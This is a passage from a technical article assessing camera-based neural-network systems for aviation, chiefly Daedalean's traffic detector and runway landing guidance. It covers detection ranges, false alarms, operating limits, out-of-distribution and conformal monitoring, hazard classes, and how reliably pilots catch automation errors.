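Pilots are much better at spotting other aircraft when they receive an alert. *Modeling of Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1989) reports earlier tests in which six pilots used a prototype of TCAS, a collision avoidance system that shows nearby traffic on a display. They saw the other aircraft in 57 of 66 encounters, at a median distance of 1.4 nautical miles. The fitted $\beta$ was about eight times as large as without the display, so one second of searching with it was about as effective as eight seconds without it. These pilots knew that another aircraft would intercept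 them from time to time, which may account for some of the difference. In five of the nine misses, the pilot was following a TCAS instruction to climb, and the raised nose hid the aircraft passing below.

### Traffic that does not transmit

TCAS sends a radio signal and listens for replies from other aircraft's transponders. A newer system, ADS-B, has each aircraft broadcast its position. Neither system can detect an aircraft that transmits nothing. According to the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), American rules require ADS-B mainly around busier airports and above 10,000 feet, and the requirement applies to aircraft originally certified with an electrical system. Many gliders, balloons and older light aircraft can therefore legally fly without it at the heights where private pilots spend most of their time. Birds and many drones do not transmit either.

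Some aircraft transmit only part of what TCAS needs. In 1986 an airliner and a small Piper collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The Piper's transponder did not report altitude, so TCAS could not have issued an instruction to climb or descend, but its display could have shown the airliner's crew where to look. Andrews calculated that the crew had a 42% chance of seeing the Piper at least 12 seconds before impact, and that the display would have raised it to 95%.

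A camera can provide the same kind of cue without any equipment on the other aircraft. However, it works only in daylight and clear weather, so Daedalean designed its traffic detector to supplement TCAS.

### From a few pixels to an alert

EASA and Daedalean analysed this detector in a joint project. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a 12-megapixel camera in the nose. Conventional software masks any parts of the aircraft that appear in the picture, evens out the brightness and cuts the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. Each picture gives about 54 tiles if they do not overlap.

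The tiles limit how much memory the network needs and preserve detail. If the camera covers 60 degrees, the 11-metre wingspan of a Cessna 172 takes up about 14 pixels at a distance of 3.2 kilometres. Shrinking the whole picture to the width of one tile would reduce that to fewer than two pixels. Cima and colleagues show a picture in which a helicopter occupies a single pixel.

For each object it detects, the network outputs a box and a score for each possible category. The scores might be 0.4 for an aeroplane, 0.2 for a helicopter, 0.1 for a drone, 0.1 for an unknown object and 0.2 for no object. The first four add up to 0.8, so something is probably there, but its type is uncertain. Presence matters more than type for avoiding a collision. The scores are probabilities only if they match how often detections are correct, so that about 70% of detections with a score of 0.7 are right. Cima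 and colleagues warn that the scores of modern networks often do not match accuracy in this way.

After subtracting the camera's own movement, a tracker links the boxes from successive pictures, much as in the landing system. A new box starts a tentative track, which the system reports only after further detections confirm it. About once a second, the system outputs the position, size, category and time to collision of each confirmed track. It also supplies a small picture of the object so the pilot can check whether it is an aircraft.

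A single camera cannot easily distinguish a small drone nearby from a large aircraft far away, which is the scale ambiguity that Daedalean's landing system resolves with a runway database. No database lists the size of an unknown aircraft, but the time to collision does not depend on it. An aircraft of width $s$ at distance $r$ fills an angle of about $\theta = s/r$, and at closing speed $v$ this angle grows at a rate of $\dot\theta = sv/r^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

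$$\frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} = \frac{r}{v}$$

which is the time to collision. The difficulty is that $\dot\theta$ is tiny at first. An aircraft that is 14 pixels wide and 26 seconds away grows by only about half a pixel per second. Pilots have the same problem, which the FAA calls the "blossom effect": the other aircraft seems to hang motionless for a long time and then suddenly fills the window. Cima and colleagues left the analysis of the tracker out of the public version of their report for confidentiality, so it does not show how accurately Daedalean's system estimates the time to collision.

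### Missed aircraft and false alarms

A camera taking six pictures a second produces more than a million tiles an hour, and nearly all of them contain no aircraft. If the network put a false box in one tile in 10,000, it would produce more than 100 false boxes an hour. Developers can raise the minimum score for a detection or require more detections in a row. Both measures reduce false alarms, but they can also delay the detection of an approaching aircraft.

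*Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) measures the trade-off between false alarms and detection range in head-on encounters with aircraft seen against the ground. When the system required an aircraft to be present in 16 successive frames, it gave 48 false alarms an hour. Requiring 31 frames eliminated the false alarms in the recordings, with an average detection range of 1,560 metres. At a closing speed of 240 knots, the two aircraft would close that distance in less than 13 seconds.

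Detection against the sky is usually easier, though clouds can cause false alarms. James, Ford and Molloy (2019), in *A Novel Technique for Rejecting Non-Aircraft Artefacts*, tested a method for recognising such clutter on recordings of a Cessna 172 approaching a ScanEagle drone. It gave an average detection range of 2,445 metres without false alarms, 218 metres more than before. This result and the earlier one come from different recordings and methods, so the gap of almost 900 metres is only a rough guide to how much the background matters. In both papers, James and colleagues chose settings that gave no false alarms on the recordings they had, and new terrain or clouds could well produce some. *AirTrack* (2022) instead uses several detection stages in succession and a second classifier that checks the results.

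Daedalean's 2023 product page, *Visual traffic detection*, gives better figures than these, with more than 95% of intruding aircraft tracked and less than one false alarm an hour. The page does not describe the test that produced these figures. Both depend heavily on the background and on how close an aircraft may come before the system has to detect it, so they are hard to compare with the academic results.

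Some false detections persist from one image to the next, as with the river in Florida. Cima and colleagues mention traffic cones that a network consistently misidentified as helicopters. The system suppresses its output below 300 feet, partly to avoid alerts about things on the ground.

Cima and colleagues classify an unannounced failure of the advisory version as major if no aircraft is on a collision course, and as hazardous if one is. A pilot can check a false alarm against the small picture on the display, but nothing on the display indicates that the network has missed an aircraft. In an autonomous aircraft, an unannounced failure with a threat present is catastrophic. Misleading detections are also catastrophic, because the aircraft might dive near the ground to avoid something that does not exist.

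### Leonardo's helicopter encounters

The most detailed public account of Daedalean's traffic detector in flight comes from tests by Leonardo, an Italian aerospace company. The company flew them from its factory in Świdnik, Poland, between July and September 2023, according to *Leonardo and Daedalean Complete Flight Testing of AI Capabilities for Advanced Navigation*, a company press release published by Future Transport News. Two helicopters, one mainly white and one black, took turns as the target. A tablet showed the system's output to a flight test engineer while the pilots flew.

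Future Transport News' *A Deep Dive into Leonardo's Tests of Daedalean's OmniX*, also written by Daedalean, describes three kinds of encounter.

| Encounter | Height difference | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 500 feet | Detection typically out to 2.5 nautical miles |
| Crossing | About 500 feet | Especially good within 2 nautical miles, some detections at 3 |
| One following the other | 1,500 to 3,000 feet | Continuous tracking at 0.4 to 1.2 nautical miles |

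The crews flew above and below the horizon to test each helicopter colour against the sky and the ground. Detection against the sky was never a problem. Against the ground it was usually reliable, but it depended on the light, the helicopter's colour and the viewing angle. Across more than 50 encounters, the system detected the other helicopter over 90% of the time.

A range of 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 kilometres) would be very useful because it leaves about 37 seconds at a closing speed of 240 knots. But the distances come from the system's own readings, and distance is what a single camera measures worst. Daedalean does not report a comparison with satellite positions from both helicopters, which would have been much stronger evidence. It also does not say how early a detection had to come to count towards the 90%. If a first detection at half a mile counted, some of these successes would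 have come too late to be much use. Daedalean gives no false alarm rate for the roughly 40 hours of flying.

The encounters in which one helicopter followed the other were probably the least demanding. With a height difference of 1,500 feet and a horizontal distance of 0.45 nautical miles, the other helicopter is nearly 30 degrees above or below the horizon, far from a collision course. It also looks large at such short distances.

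Two other trials add little evidence on performance. Eclipse Aerospace fitted two Daedalean cameras to a light jet and flew it around Albuquerque, mainly to evaluate traffic detection in critical phases of flight. Future Transport News reports the aims but no results. Moog, an American manufacturer, flew Daedalean's system on a Bell OH-58 helicopter. According to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, a sponsored article from 2025, the camera-based navigation worked in closed loop with the helicopter's flight management system. The flights also included traffic detection, but the article gives no figures for it.

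### PilotEye and the time a pilot has left

Avidyne, whose pilot flew the Florida landing tests, worked with Daedalean to turn the traffic detector into a product called PilotEye. It had yet to be certified when the companies announced its range. Its three cameras together cover 220 degrees, and it shows traffic on a cockpit display. The pilot can zoom in on an aircraft using an iPad. Aerospace Testing International reported in May 2023 that PilotEye could detect a Cessna 172 at 2 miles (3.2 kilometres) and a 9-kilogram drone at a few hundred yards. The publication did not report how often the system achieved these ranges or against what background.

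Two light aircraft flying towards each other at 120 knots each have a closing speed of 240 knots, or about 123 metres per second. Detection at 3.2 kilometres then leaves

$$t = \frac{3200\ \text{m}}{123\ \text{m/s}} \approx 26\ \text{s}$$

The FAA circular gives 12.5 seconds as the time a pilot needs to avoid a collision, based on US naval data. Seeing the object and recognising it as an aircraft takes 1.1 seconds, realising that it is on a collision course takes 5, and deciding which way to turn takes 4. Moving the controls takes 0.4 seconds, and the aircraft takes 2 seconds to respond. This leaves 13 seconds for the system to confirm the track and for the pilot to notice the alert and find the other aircraft.

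Andrews's model gives an idea of whether that is enough. If the pilot starts looking in the right place with 26 seconds left and searches as well as the pilots with TCAS, the chance of seeing a light aircraft before 12.5 seconds remain is about 85% in moderately clear air. If confirming the track and reading the display take four seconds, the chance falls to about 80%. Without an alert, it is about 30%. This large improvement depends on the camera detecting the aircraft at the full advertised range and on its alert being as helpful as a TCAS display.

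The margin shrinks quickly at higher speeds. At a closing speed of 360 knots, realistic for a jet meeting a light aircraft, 3.2 kilometres leaves 17 seconds, less than five seconds more than the pilot needs. Small drones leave even less time. An aircraft flying at 120 knots covers 300 metres in about five seconds, so a pilot with the FAA's reaction time who is alerted to a hovering drone at that distance would reach it before starting to turn.

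### Detection on board drones

A drone flying beyond its operator's sight has no one on board to look for other aircraft, so it needs another way to detect them. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Autonomous Detect-and-Avoid Capabilities Demonstrated with Expanded Flight Tests* (2026) reports that draft FAA rules would let drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) routinely make such flights at low altitude in the United States. Drones can use radar, microphones or cameras to detect aircraft that do not transmit.

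DARPA, the defence research agency that funded the taxiing work, tested a single-camera system on a small drone in 2016. A Cessna 172 approached the drone from several angles and distances. DARPA (2016) stated that the flights evaluated only detection and tracking, and that it planned to test avoidance later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA, AFRL Test Track and Avoid UAV System* reported that the drone also avoided the Cessna, but this was evidently a mistake.

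An industry standard for small drones measures the whole process, from detection to avoidance, with a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{near collisions with the system}}{\text{near collisions without it}}$$

For traffic that does not transmit, the accepted risk ratio is 0.3, so the system must prevent at least 70% of the near collisions that would otherwise happen. A looser ratio of 0.5 applies to keeping a wider distance. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), a study by an FAA-funded group of universities, compared these targets with how well pilots avoid each other. The researchers used data from 137 pilots, many of whom wore eye-tracking glasses, to simulate thousands of encounters between two light aircraft. The resulting ratios were in line with the targets for most of the attentiveness levels the researchers assumed.

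The standard therefore requires a drone to do about as well as two pilots looking out for each other. That is a reasonable starting point for sharing airspace, but pilots in Andrews's flights often missed an approaching aircraft. A camera system could therefore meet the standard and still detect some aircraft too late.

### Why the tests need a second aircraft

Close encounters are rare in ordinary flying, and when one happens, there may be no record of the other aircraft's exact position. Test teams therefore send up a second aircraft to fly planned passes and record both positions. Daedalean collected training images in a similar way. Aerospace Testing International reports that Daedalean's recordings total about 500 hours and include 7,000 encounters and 1.2 million images.

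The rules that keep these passes safe also make them less realistic. Andrews's interceptor stayed 500 feet above or below the Bonanza, and the Leonardo crews used the same separation for head-on passes. At 3.2 kilometres, 500 feet puts the other aircraft 2.7 degrees from the horizon, and at one nautical mile 4.7 degrees, so it drifts across the picture as it approaches. An aircraft on a real collision course at the same height stays almost still in the picture, close to the horizon. A detector that does well on planned passes may therefore benefit from movement that would be absent on a real collision course.

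Safety rules can also remove difficult cases from the data. Andrews's team broke off a pass if the interceptor's pilot had not seen the Bonanza by the time it was two nautical miles away. On one exceptionally clear day, this happened on all three passes, so there were no results. Andrews suggests that the aircraft stood out less because the usual band of bright haze near the horizon was missing.

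Most planned passes are also level and straight, because two crews can repeat them safely. ASSURE's *A18 Final Report* (2021) describes seven rounds of drone tests that included climbing and descending into the other aircraft's path. The Leonardo encounters had no category for these manoeuvres or for sudden turns. If the crews divided their 50 or so encounters evenly among three geometries, two helicopters and two backgrounds, each combination had only about four. All the encounters took place in one part of Poland in late summer, so none were over snow or desert.

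False alarms require a different kind of test. A planned pass lasts less than a minute and has a real aircraft in view, while most false alarms will come during long stretches with no traffic, over whatever roads, rivers and buildings are below. To measure a rate as low as one an hour, a team has to record many hours of ordinary flying over varied terrain and check every alert.

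## Operating limits and the monitors that enforce them

Operating limits define the conditions in which a system may be used, such as distance from the runway, light and visibility. They lower risk partly by excluding images that a network handles badly. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the largest errors of the network that measures the runway's shape came mostly from runways that were very far away or very close, and from mistakes in the hand-drawn labels. A distant runway is small and blurred, and its edges look almost parallel. Just before the threshold, the picture changes a lot from one frame to the next, and the network had been trained on few such images. Minimum and maximum distance limits exclude the worst of these distant and close views.

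Limits also help engineers decide what to test. A team cannot photograph every possible landing, but it can list the distances, angles and light conditions it allows and check which combinations its data contains. Finally, limits keep a fallback available. For the advisory version of the system, Balduzzi and colleagues assume daylight and clear weather throughout their hazard analysis. They class a complete loss of guidance as minor because the pilot can still land by eye, which would not be possible in fog.

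### The limits of Daedalean's landing system

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway threshold | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles (about 560 to 3,700 metres) |
| Glide slope angle | 2.5 to 8 degrees |
| Lateral deviation | Up to 5 degrees |
| Height above the ground | 100 to 2,300 feet (about 30 to 700 metres) |
| Direction of view relative to the runway | Up to 30 degrees sideways and 20 degrees up or down |
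| Bank angle | Up to 30 degrees |
| Sun | More than 5 degrees above the horizon, in any season |
| Visibility | At least 4 kilometres |
| Runway | In use, hard surface, clearly visible markings, listed in the onboard database |

The whole runway must also be in the camera image. Balduzzi and colleagues do not expect the system to perform well on approaches without engine power, so a pilot whose engine has failed could not rely on it.

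These limits treat each condition separately, so an aircraft may bank by 30 degrees both at two nautical miles from the runway and at 560 metres, where few pilots would continue a landing at that angle. For the LARD 2.0 dataset, Bougacha and colleagues tightened the limits as the aircraft nears the runway, because the first version included unrealistic landings. They allow 30 degrees of bank from 6,000 to 4,500 metres, 15 degrees down to 2,500 metres, and 10 degrees after that. Tighter limits also leave the developer fewer combinations to cover with data.

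### How well the data filled the limits

Balduzzi and colleagues measured coverage by dividing the range of each of three position parameters into ten equal intervals, which gives 10³ = 1,000 boxes. About 700 contained at least one training or validation image. The empty boxes mostly represented situations that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from far to one side, or an aircraft close to the runway but pointing well away from it.

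It is reasonable not to send a pilot into those situations just to take a photograph, but the limits still allow them, and an aircraft is most likely to enter them when something has already gone wrong. Daedalean planned to fill the gaps with altered and synthetic images, which are not included in the count of 700. The company could also have narrowed the limits to exclude the empty boxes.

The 70% figure overstates coverage because one image is enough to fill a box and a full pose has six components. Dividing each component into ten intervals would make a million boxes, and Daedalean's roughly 200,000 real images could fill at most a fifth of them. Including light, weather and season would multiply the number of boxes further.

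A claim about average performance holds only if the data resembles what the system will meet in service, so the goal is not to fill every box equally. Most of Daedalean's images show approaches near the centreline at 3.5 to 4.5 degrees, which is how pilots usually fly. Balduzzi and colleagues consider this a good sign, but they did not estimate how often each condition occurs in service, which a full analysis would do.

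Other gaps involve conditions that the limits do not restrict. The data included no runways wider than 50 metres, no desert backgrounds and too little poor weather. A 60-metre-wide desert runway on a clear day is therefore within the limits, although the data contained nothing like it. This matters because the networks made much larger errors on runways left out of training.

### Checking position and picture quality

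Written operating limits only help if the pilot or the software enforces them. The Florida prototype continued to give guidance after sunset, even though software can easily calculate the sun's elevation from the time and the aircraft's position.

In Daedalean's design, conventional software estimates the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors and checks that it is within the permitted distances and angles. It also uses the runway database to check whether any runway could be in view. The position estimate can be rough, because a height error of 10 metres changes the glide slope angle by about one degree at 0.3 nautical miles and by 0.15 degrees at two. But the check becomes less reliable when satellite signals fail, which is when a camera system would be most useful as a backup. The camera's own position estimate cannot be used instead, because the check would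 then depend on the output it is meant to check.

A second set of checks applies to the image itself. Daedalean's sample requirements specify a brightness between 30 and 140, a contrast between 25 and 95, and a sharpness above 4.5. These measures partly stand in for visibility, which the camera does not measure directly. They may miss local problems, since glare over one end of the runway can leave the image's average brightness within range. Engineers can derive the ranges from the written limits or from the images they have collected. Using collected images is easier, but any gaps in the collection carry over into the check.

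The Kalman filter, which smooths the position estimates, allows a further check. The system can withhold guidance when the filter's own uncertainty is too large. It can also test whether new measurements agree with the filter's predictions. For a predicted height $\hat h$ and a measured height $z$, with standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{pred}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{meas}}$, a suitable measure is

$$q = \frac{(z - \hat h)^2}{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{meas}}^2}$$

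If the stated uncertainties are right, $q$ averages 1 over time. A prediction of 150 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres, followed by a measurement of 160 metres with a standard deviation of 6 metres, gives a $q$ of 2.2. A single value of 2.2 is normal, but an average of 2.2 over a whole approach would mean that the errors are larger than the system estimates. A constant error does not show up in $q$, because the filter's predictions soon contain the same error.

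### Out-of-distribution detection

The checks described so far cover only properties that engineers thought to list. Out-of-distribution detection instead tests whether an input resembles the development data as a whole. Cima and colleagues call this essential for guaranteeing performance on new data.

Daedalean's detector relies on the uncertainty that the group of four networks estimates for the six numbers describing the runway. Write $V_{ij}$ for the estimated variances and covariances of those numbers, and $\bar\sigma_i$ for the typical standard deviation of number $i$ on the training images. The score of a crop $x$ is the size, or norm, of a rescaled matrix:

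$$S(x) = \left\lVert \left( \frac{V_{ij}(x)}{\bar\sigma_i\,\bar\sigma_j} \right) \right\rVert$$

The division is necessary because some of the six numbers are angles and others are distances in the picture. If the uncertainty of any one number is three times its typical value, the score is at least 9. The detector rejects any crop whose score exceeds a fixed threshold.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the detector on validation images of runways and on false detections collected in flight, which contain no runways. They report results for three thresholds, each a multiple of the 99th-percentile score on the training images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

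| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Runway crops rejected, per 1,000 | False crops accepted, per 1,000 runway crops tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.953 | 0.991 | 47 | 9 |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 0.964 | 0.986 | 36 | 14 |
| 1.06 | 0.991 | 0.876 | 9 | 140 |

Recall is the share of a class that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its finds that belong to the class. The class in the table must be valid runway crops, although the text by Balduzzi and colleagues implies that it is out-of-distribution images. Recall in the table rises with the threshold, but a higher threshold rejects fewer crops, so recall for out-of-distribution images could not rise. The last row also supports this reading, because a threshold near the 99% mark should accept about 99% of familiar images.

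At the chosen threshold, the detector accepts 96.4% of runway crops, and 98.6% of the crops it accepts contain a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues do not report how many false crops were in the test, so the exact share it rejects cannot be calculated. The loosest setting accepted 140 false crops for every 1,000 runway crops, so the test included at least that many. The chosen setting accepted 14 for every 1,000 runway crops, so it rejected at least about 90% of the false crops.

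Balduzzi and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises recall times precision, which gives both kinds of mistake similar weight. Accepting something other than a runway is the more dangerous mistake because it can produce wrong guidance, whereas rejecting a runway briefly interrupts the guidance. A threshold of 0.60 would accept over a third fewer non-runway crops and reject 11 more runway crops per 1,000. This would mainly reduce the operating range, since the rejected runways in the published examples are hard to see, very far away or very close.

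The test covers only one kind of unfamiliar input. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a detector also needs testing on approaches outside the operating limits and on pictures with optical faults, but they report no such results. The score also depends on the networks being uncertain about unfamiliar images. At one stage of development, the networks' predicted uncertainty was far too small on runways left out of training, so some unfamiliar runways may score as familiar.

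This dependence is a bigger problem for an autonomous aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues class the loss of all monitoring as major when the system advises a pilot, so the monitoring function needs development assurance level C. When the system lands the aircraft by itself, they class the loss as catastrophic, and the function needs level A. EASA's 2024 guidance did not allow trained networks at level A, and this detector uses the outputs of the networks it monitors. An autonomous system would therefore need monitors that work without the network, as the experimental taxiing monitors did.

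### Hard cases inside every limit

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor that researchers often confuse, and applies them to runway detection. The first checks whether inputs are within the operating limits. The second, out-of-distribution detection, checks for inputs that are within those limits but unlike the training data. The third checks for inputs that are "out of model scope", meaning that a particular network performs unacceptably on them, however familiar they are. A network can succeed on an unfamiliar image and fail on a familiar one, so out-of-distribution detection is only a rough guide to errors.

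Dario and colleagues also explain why written limits are bound to be incomplete. Engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions. People describe those conditions in terms like visibility, but a network may react to something nobody listed, as the taxiing network TaxiNet did to the aircraft's own shadow.

Several cases from the landing tests, or close variants of them, show which checks could help:

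| Case | Within the limits? | Similar to the training data? | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach after sunset | No | Partly | Sun elevation calculated from time and position |
| Desert runway on a clear day | Yes | No | Out-of-distribution detection |
| River with bridges, seen during an approach | Yes | No | Out-of-distribution detection, runway database |
| Parallel runway instead of the intended one | Yes | Yes | Accurate position, or confirmation by the pilot |
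| Wrong runway width in the database | Yes | Yes | Independent measurement of height |

A position check would have ruled out the river in Florida, which appeared during cruise, but a similar river beside an airport would be harder to rule out.

A parallel runway is harder still. Daedalean measures lateral deviation from a point two kilometres beyond the threshold, so at a distance of $d$ metres before the threshold the 5-degree limit allows a sideways offset of

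$$y = (d + 2000)\tan 5^\circ$$

This lateral limit is about 500 metres at two nautical miles and 224 metres at 0.3 nautical miles. If two parallel runways start level with each other and their centrelines are less than 224 metres apart, an aircraft lined up with one is within the lateral limit for the other throughout the approach. Out-of-distribution detection does not help either, because the image shows a normal runway.

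If the database has the wrong runway width, the camera image still looks normal, so detecting the error requires a height from another source. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) took height from the aircraft's barometer for a different reason, which was that their simulated landing system estimated altitude less reliably from the camera. They also wrote landing requirements in a formal language, checked them against data from two real flights, and used a search program to look for simulated approaches that violated them. Such a search can find bad combinations of conditions that a count of filled boxes would miss.

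A monitor can also check the network's output. The corner check that Valentin and colleagues adapted from satellite navigation does this, and it can reject a bad result even when the image resembles the training data. Fewer tools are available for the first step, finding the runway. Dario and colleagues note that most out-of-distribution detectors were designed to monitor networks that classify images, and that very few exist for networks that locate objects.

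### Conformal prediction for the runway box

If the detector's box cuts off part of the runway, the next network may not receive all the corners, and the pose estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than three are visible. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025), a study with Airbus researchers, uses conformal prediction to widen the box by a margin with a statistical guarantee. The method works with an already trained network and does not assume that errors follow a bell curve.

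It needs a calibration set, meaning labelled images that engineers did not use for training. For each image, they measure how far the true runway extends beyond the predicted box on each of the four sides. For the left side, with predicted edge $\hat x_{\min}$ and true edge $x_{\min}$, this is

$$r = \hat x_{\min} - x_{\min}$$

A positive $r$ means the box cuts off part of the runway. Engineers sort the $n$ values of $r$ for that side and use the $k$-th smallest as the margin. If a new image is sampled in the same way as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The margin is therefore large enough with probability at least $k/(n+1)$.

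The box has four sides, and any of them can fail. To keep the total risk below a chosen level $\alpha$, Zouzou and colleagues allow each side a quarter of it:

$$k = \left\lceil (n+1)\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{4}\right) \right\rceil$$

For a total risk of 10% and 999 calibration boxes, the margin on each side is the 975th smallest error. Zouzou and colleagues test margins in pixels and margins proportional to the size of the box. Proportional margins suit landing better in principle, because ten pixels is a much larger share of a distant runway's box than of a near one's.

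A wide enough margin would always enclose the runway, but it would waste resolution. Zouzou and colleagues therefore count a detection as robust only if the box encloses the whole runway and still overlaps it closely. Daedalean makes the same trade-off with a fixed threefold enlargement, so the runway spans about 43 of the crop's 128 pixels. Conformal margins could allow a tighter crop with a known risk of cutting off part of the runway.

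Conformal prediction's guarantee applies only to runways that the detector has found. It is also an average over all images, so a 10% risk could mean failure on one image in ten during every approach, or on every image during one hazy approach in ten. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration set. Conformal prediction does not check that assumption, so it still needs operating limits and out-of-distribution detection.

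Achieving a small risk also requires a lot of data. The margin is finite only if $n + 1$ is at least $4/\alpha$, so a risk of one in 100,000 per picture requires at least 399,999 calibration boxes. Boxes from near-identical pictures of the same approach do not count separately toward this total.

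## The pilot as monitor, and equipment that only advises

Operating limits and monitors let some errors through, such as a height calculated from the wrong runway width. When a machine-learning vision system only advises, the remaining protection is a pilot who can see that the advice is wrong. A hazard analysis can rely heavily on this protection, although experiments show that people don't monitor automation reliably.

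### One fault, two hazard classes

Balduzzi and colleagues analysed the hazards of using Daedalean's landing system to advise a pilot in daylight and clear weather, and to guide an aircraft that lands itself with no human involved. They included the second use only as an example.

| Failure | Advising a pilot | Landing the aircraft alone |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
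| Guidance lost, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |

Failures with a warning are minor whether the system advises a pilot or guides an autopilot, because the analysis assumes there is another way to land. Limiting the system to advice therefore helps only with failures that come without a warning. If the guidance disappears without a warning, a pilot notices and lands by eye, whereas an autopilot would hold its attitude or altitude until another system recognised that the approach had stopped. If the guidance is wrong, a pilot can look outside and correct the approach, but an autopilot would follow the guidance and could fly into the ground.

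The development assurance level for the guidance function therefore rises from C to A. Balduzzi and colleagues assign runway detection level D in both uses, which is harder to justify. Their fault tree lists locking on to the wrong runway, or to something that is not a runway, as causes of wrong guidance. They do not list false detections as a failure condition for the autonomous aircraft. Level D is reasonable there only if some other part of the system reliably rejects false runways.

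Limiting a system to advice helps less with traffic detection than with landing, because a pilot knows where to look for a runway but not for an aircraft the system has missed.

### What the "major" rating assumes

Balduzzi and colleagues rate unannounced wrong guidance as only major because they expect the crew to notice it by looking outside, correct the flight path and land another way. The pilot must therefore be able to see the runway, be looking at it, notice the error and have time to correct it. Roughly,

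$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{wrong guidance}) \times P(\text{pilot fails to correct it})$$

For large aeroplanes, major failures are allowed to occur 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. If every uncorrected error caused a crash, the pilot could miss only one error in 10,000. The FAA's looser limits for the smallest single-engine aeroplanes would allow about one miss in 100. These figures are stricter than necessary because many errors are too small to cause a crash, but even a much looser standard would require a very reliable pilot.

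Seeing the runway is the easiest condition to meet. Daedalean's limits require at least 4 kilometres of visibility, and guidance starts no more than 3.7 kilometres out, so even in the worst permitted weather the runway should just be visible when guidance begins. At dusk in Florida, the FAA pilots could still see a runway that the system did not detect. That is safer than guidance continuing after the pilots can no longer see the runway.

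It is less certain that the pilot will be looking. In *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015), 16 Boeing 747 pilots monitored simulated descents and had to call out each assigned altitude. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours and had an experimenter sitting behind them, yet they missed 35 of 142 calls (25%). They made only 42% of the calls that came due while they were busy with something else, such as talking to air traffic control, compared with 82% of the rest. The experimenter also asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about, and 36% of the time it had nothing to do with the flight.

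Missing an altitude call is different from missing a hazard, and a pilot flying the approach by hand has more reason to look outside than one watching a colleague. But a private pilot flying alone also has to handle the radio and prepare the aircraft for landing, and interruptions most clearly led to missed calls. More people in the cockpit do not always help. Casner and Schooler cite a 2013 crash in San Francisco in which none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft had become too slow, although the airspeed was in plain view. Similarly, *Thoughts in flight* cites experiments in which pilots using a lot of automation could not answer basic questions about their situation, or even say where they were.

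A pilot who is looking outside may still not notice the error. Murray, Allison and Palmisano (2009), in *Glideslope perception during aircraft landing*, tested how well people judge the angle of an approach from simulated views of a runway. Even in daylight scenes, 11 of 16 subjects could not reliably detect differences of less than 2 degrees. At one nautical mile from the runway, a 2-degree difference separates an aircraft 97 metres high on a three-degree path from one 32 metres high on a one-degree path. A pilot on a real approach also has an altimeter and watches the view change, so the experiment probably understates what pilots can notice. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that a pilot will notice a moderate error by looking outside.

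### How long pilots take to react

In *Automation in General Aviation*, Beringer and Harris (1997) measured how long pilots of small aircraft take to respond to autopilot faults. Certification practice assumed that a pilot would act within three seconds of recognising a fault, or one second on approach. The pilots flew a simulated Piper Malibu and believed the study was about routine autopilot use.

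Pilots responded fastest to obvious faults. When the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees a second, half the pilots had disconnected it after about three seconds. At 6 degrees a second, pilots whose first response was to disconnect it took 5.9 seconds on average. Others first tried to overpower it, and one pilot took 107 seconds to disconnect it.

Pilots took much longer to notice slow faults. When the nose drifted up by 0.2 degrees a second, even the pilots who disconnected the autopilot without first overpowering it took 17.7 seconds on average. By then, the nose would have moved about 3.5 degrees. Three pilots never identified the fault and flew by hand with the autopilot still engaged. Slightly wrong landing guidance is more like this drift than like a sudden roll, because nothing about the aircraft's movement feels unusual.

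Daedalean's design stops giving guidance 0.3 nautical miles from the runway threshold. At 80 knots, a light aircraft is then 13 to 14 seconds from the threshold and about 29 metres high on a three-degree path. The pilot has some time to look up and correct the approach, but may already be below that height after following wrong guidance. For simplicity, Balduzzi and colleagues classify wrong guidance the same way throughout descent, approach and landing. A fuller analysis would treat the last part of the approach separately, because a pilot has over a minute to notice an error two miles out.

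### Test crews and private pilots

Test crews meet these conditions more easily than private pilots do, because they expect the system to fail and usually have help. In Florida, two FAA observers watched the display while the pilot flew, and ATTOL's A350 carried two pilots and three flight test engineers. A private pilot is often alone and may have used the same equipment for years without seeing it fail.

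Beringer and Harris found that pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently tended to respond faster to several of the faults. In their second study, flying experience was not significantly related to performance. Recent practice with failures may therefore matter more than total flight hours, and test pilots get far more of that practice. No US regulation at the time required private pilots to train on an autopilot before using one. Among the pilots in the second study, the median time since such training was three years.

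UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, a summary of the 747 study, suggests that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers work, however carefully airlines select or train them. The experiment cannot show this because it did not compare pilots with different training. Pilots who had recently experienced failures responded faster, which suggests that practice may help pilots recognise and handle faults, even if it does not stop their minds from wandering. Either way, a test crew that catches every error provides little evidence that private pilots would.

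### Checking the runway outline by eye

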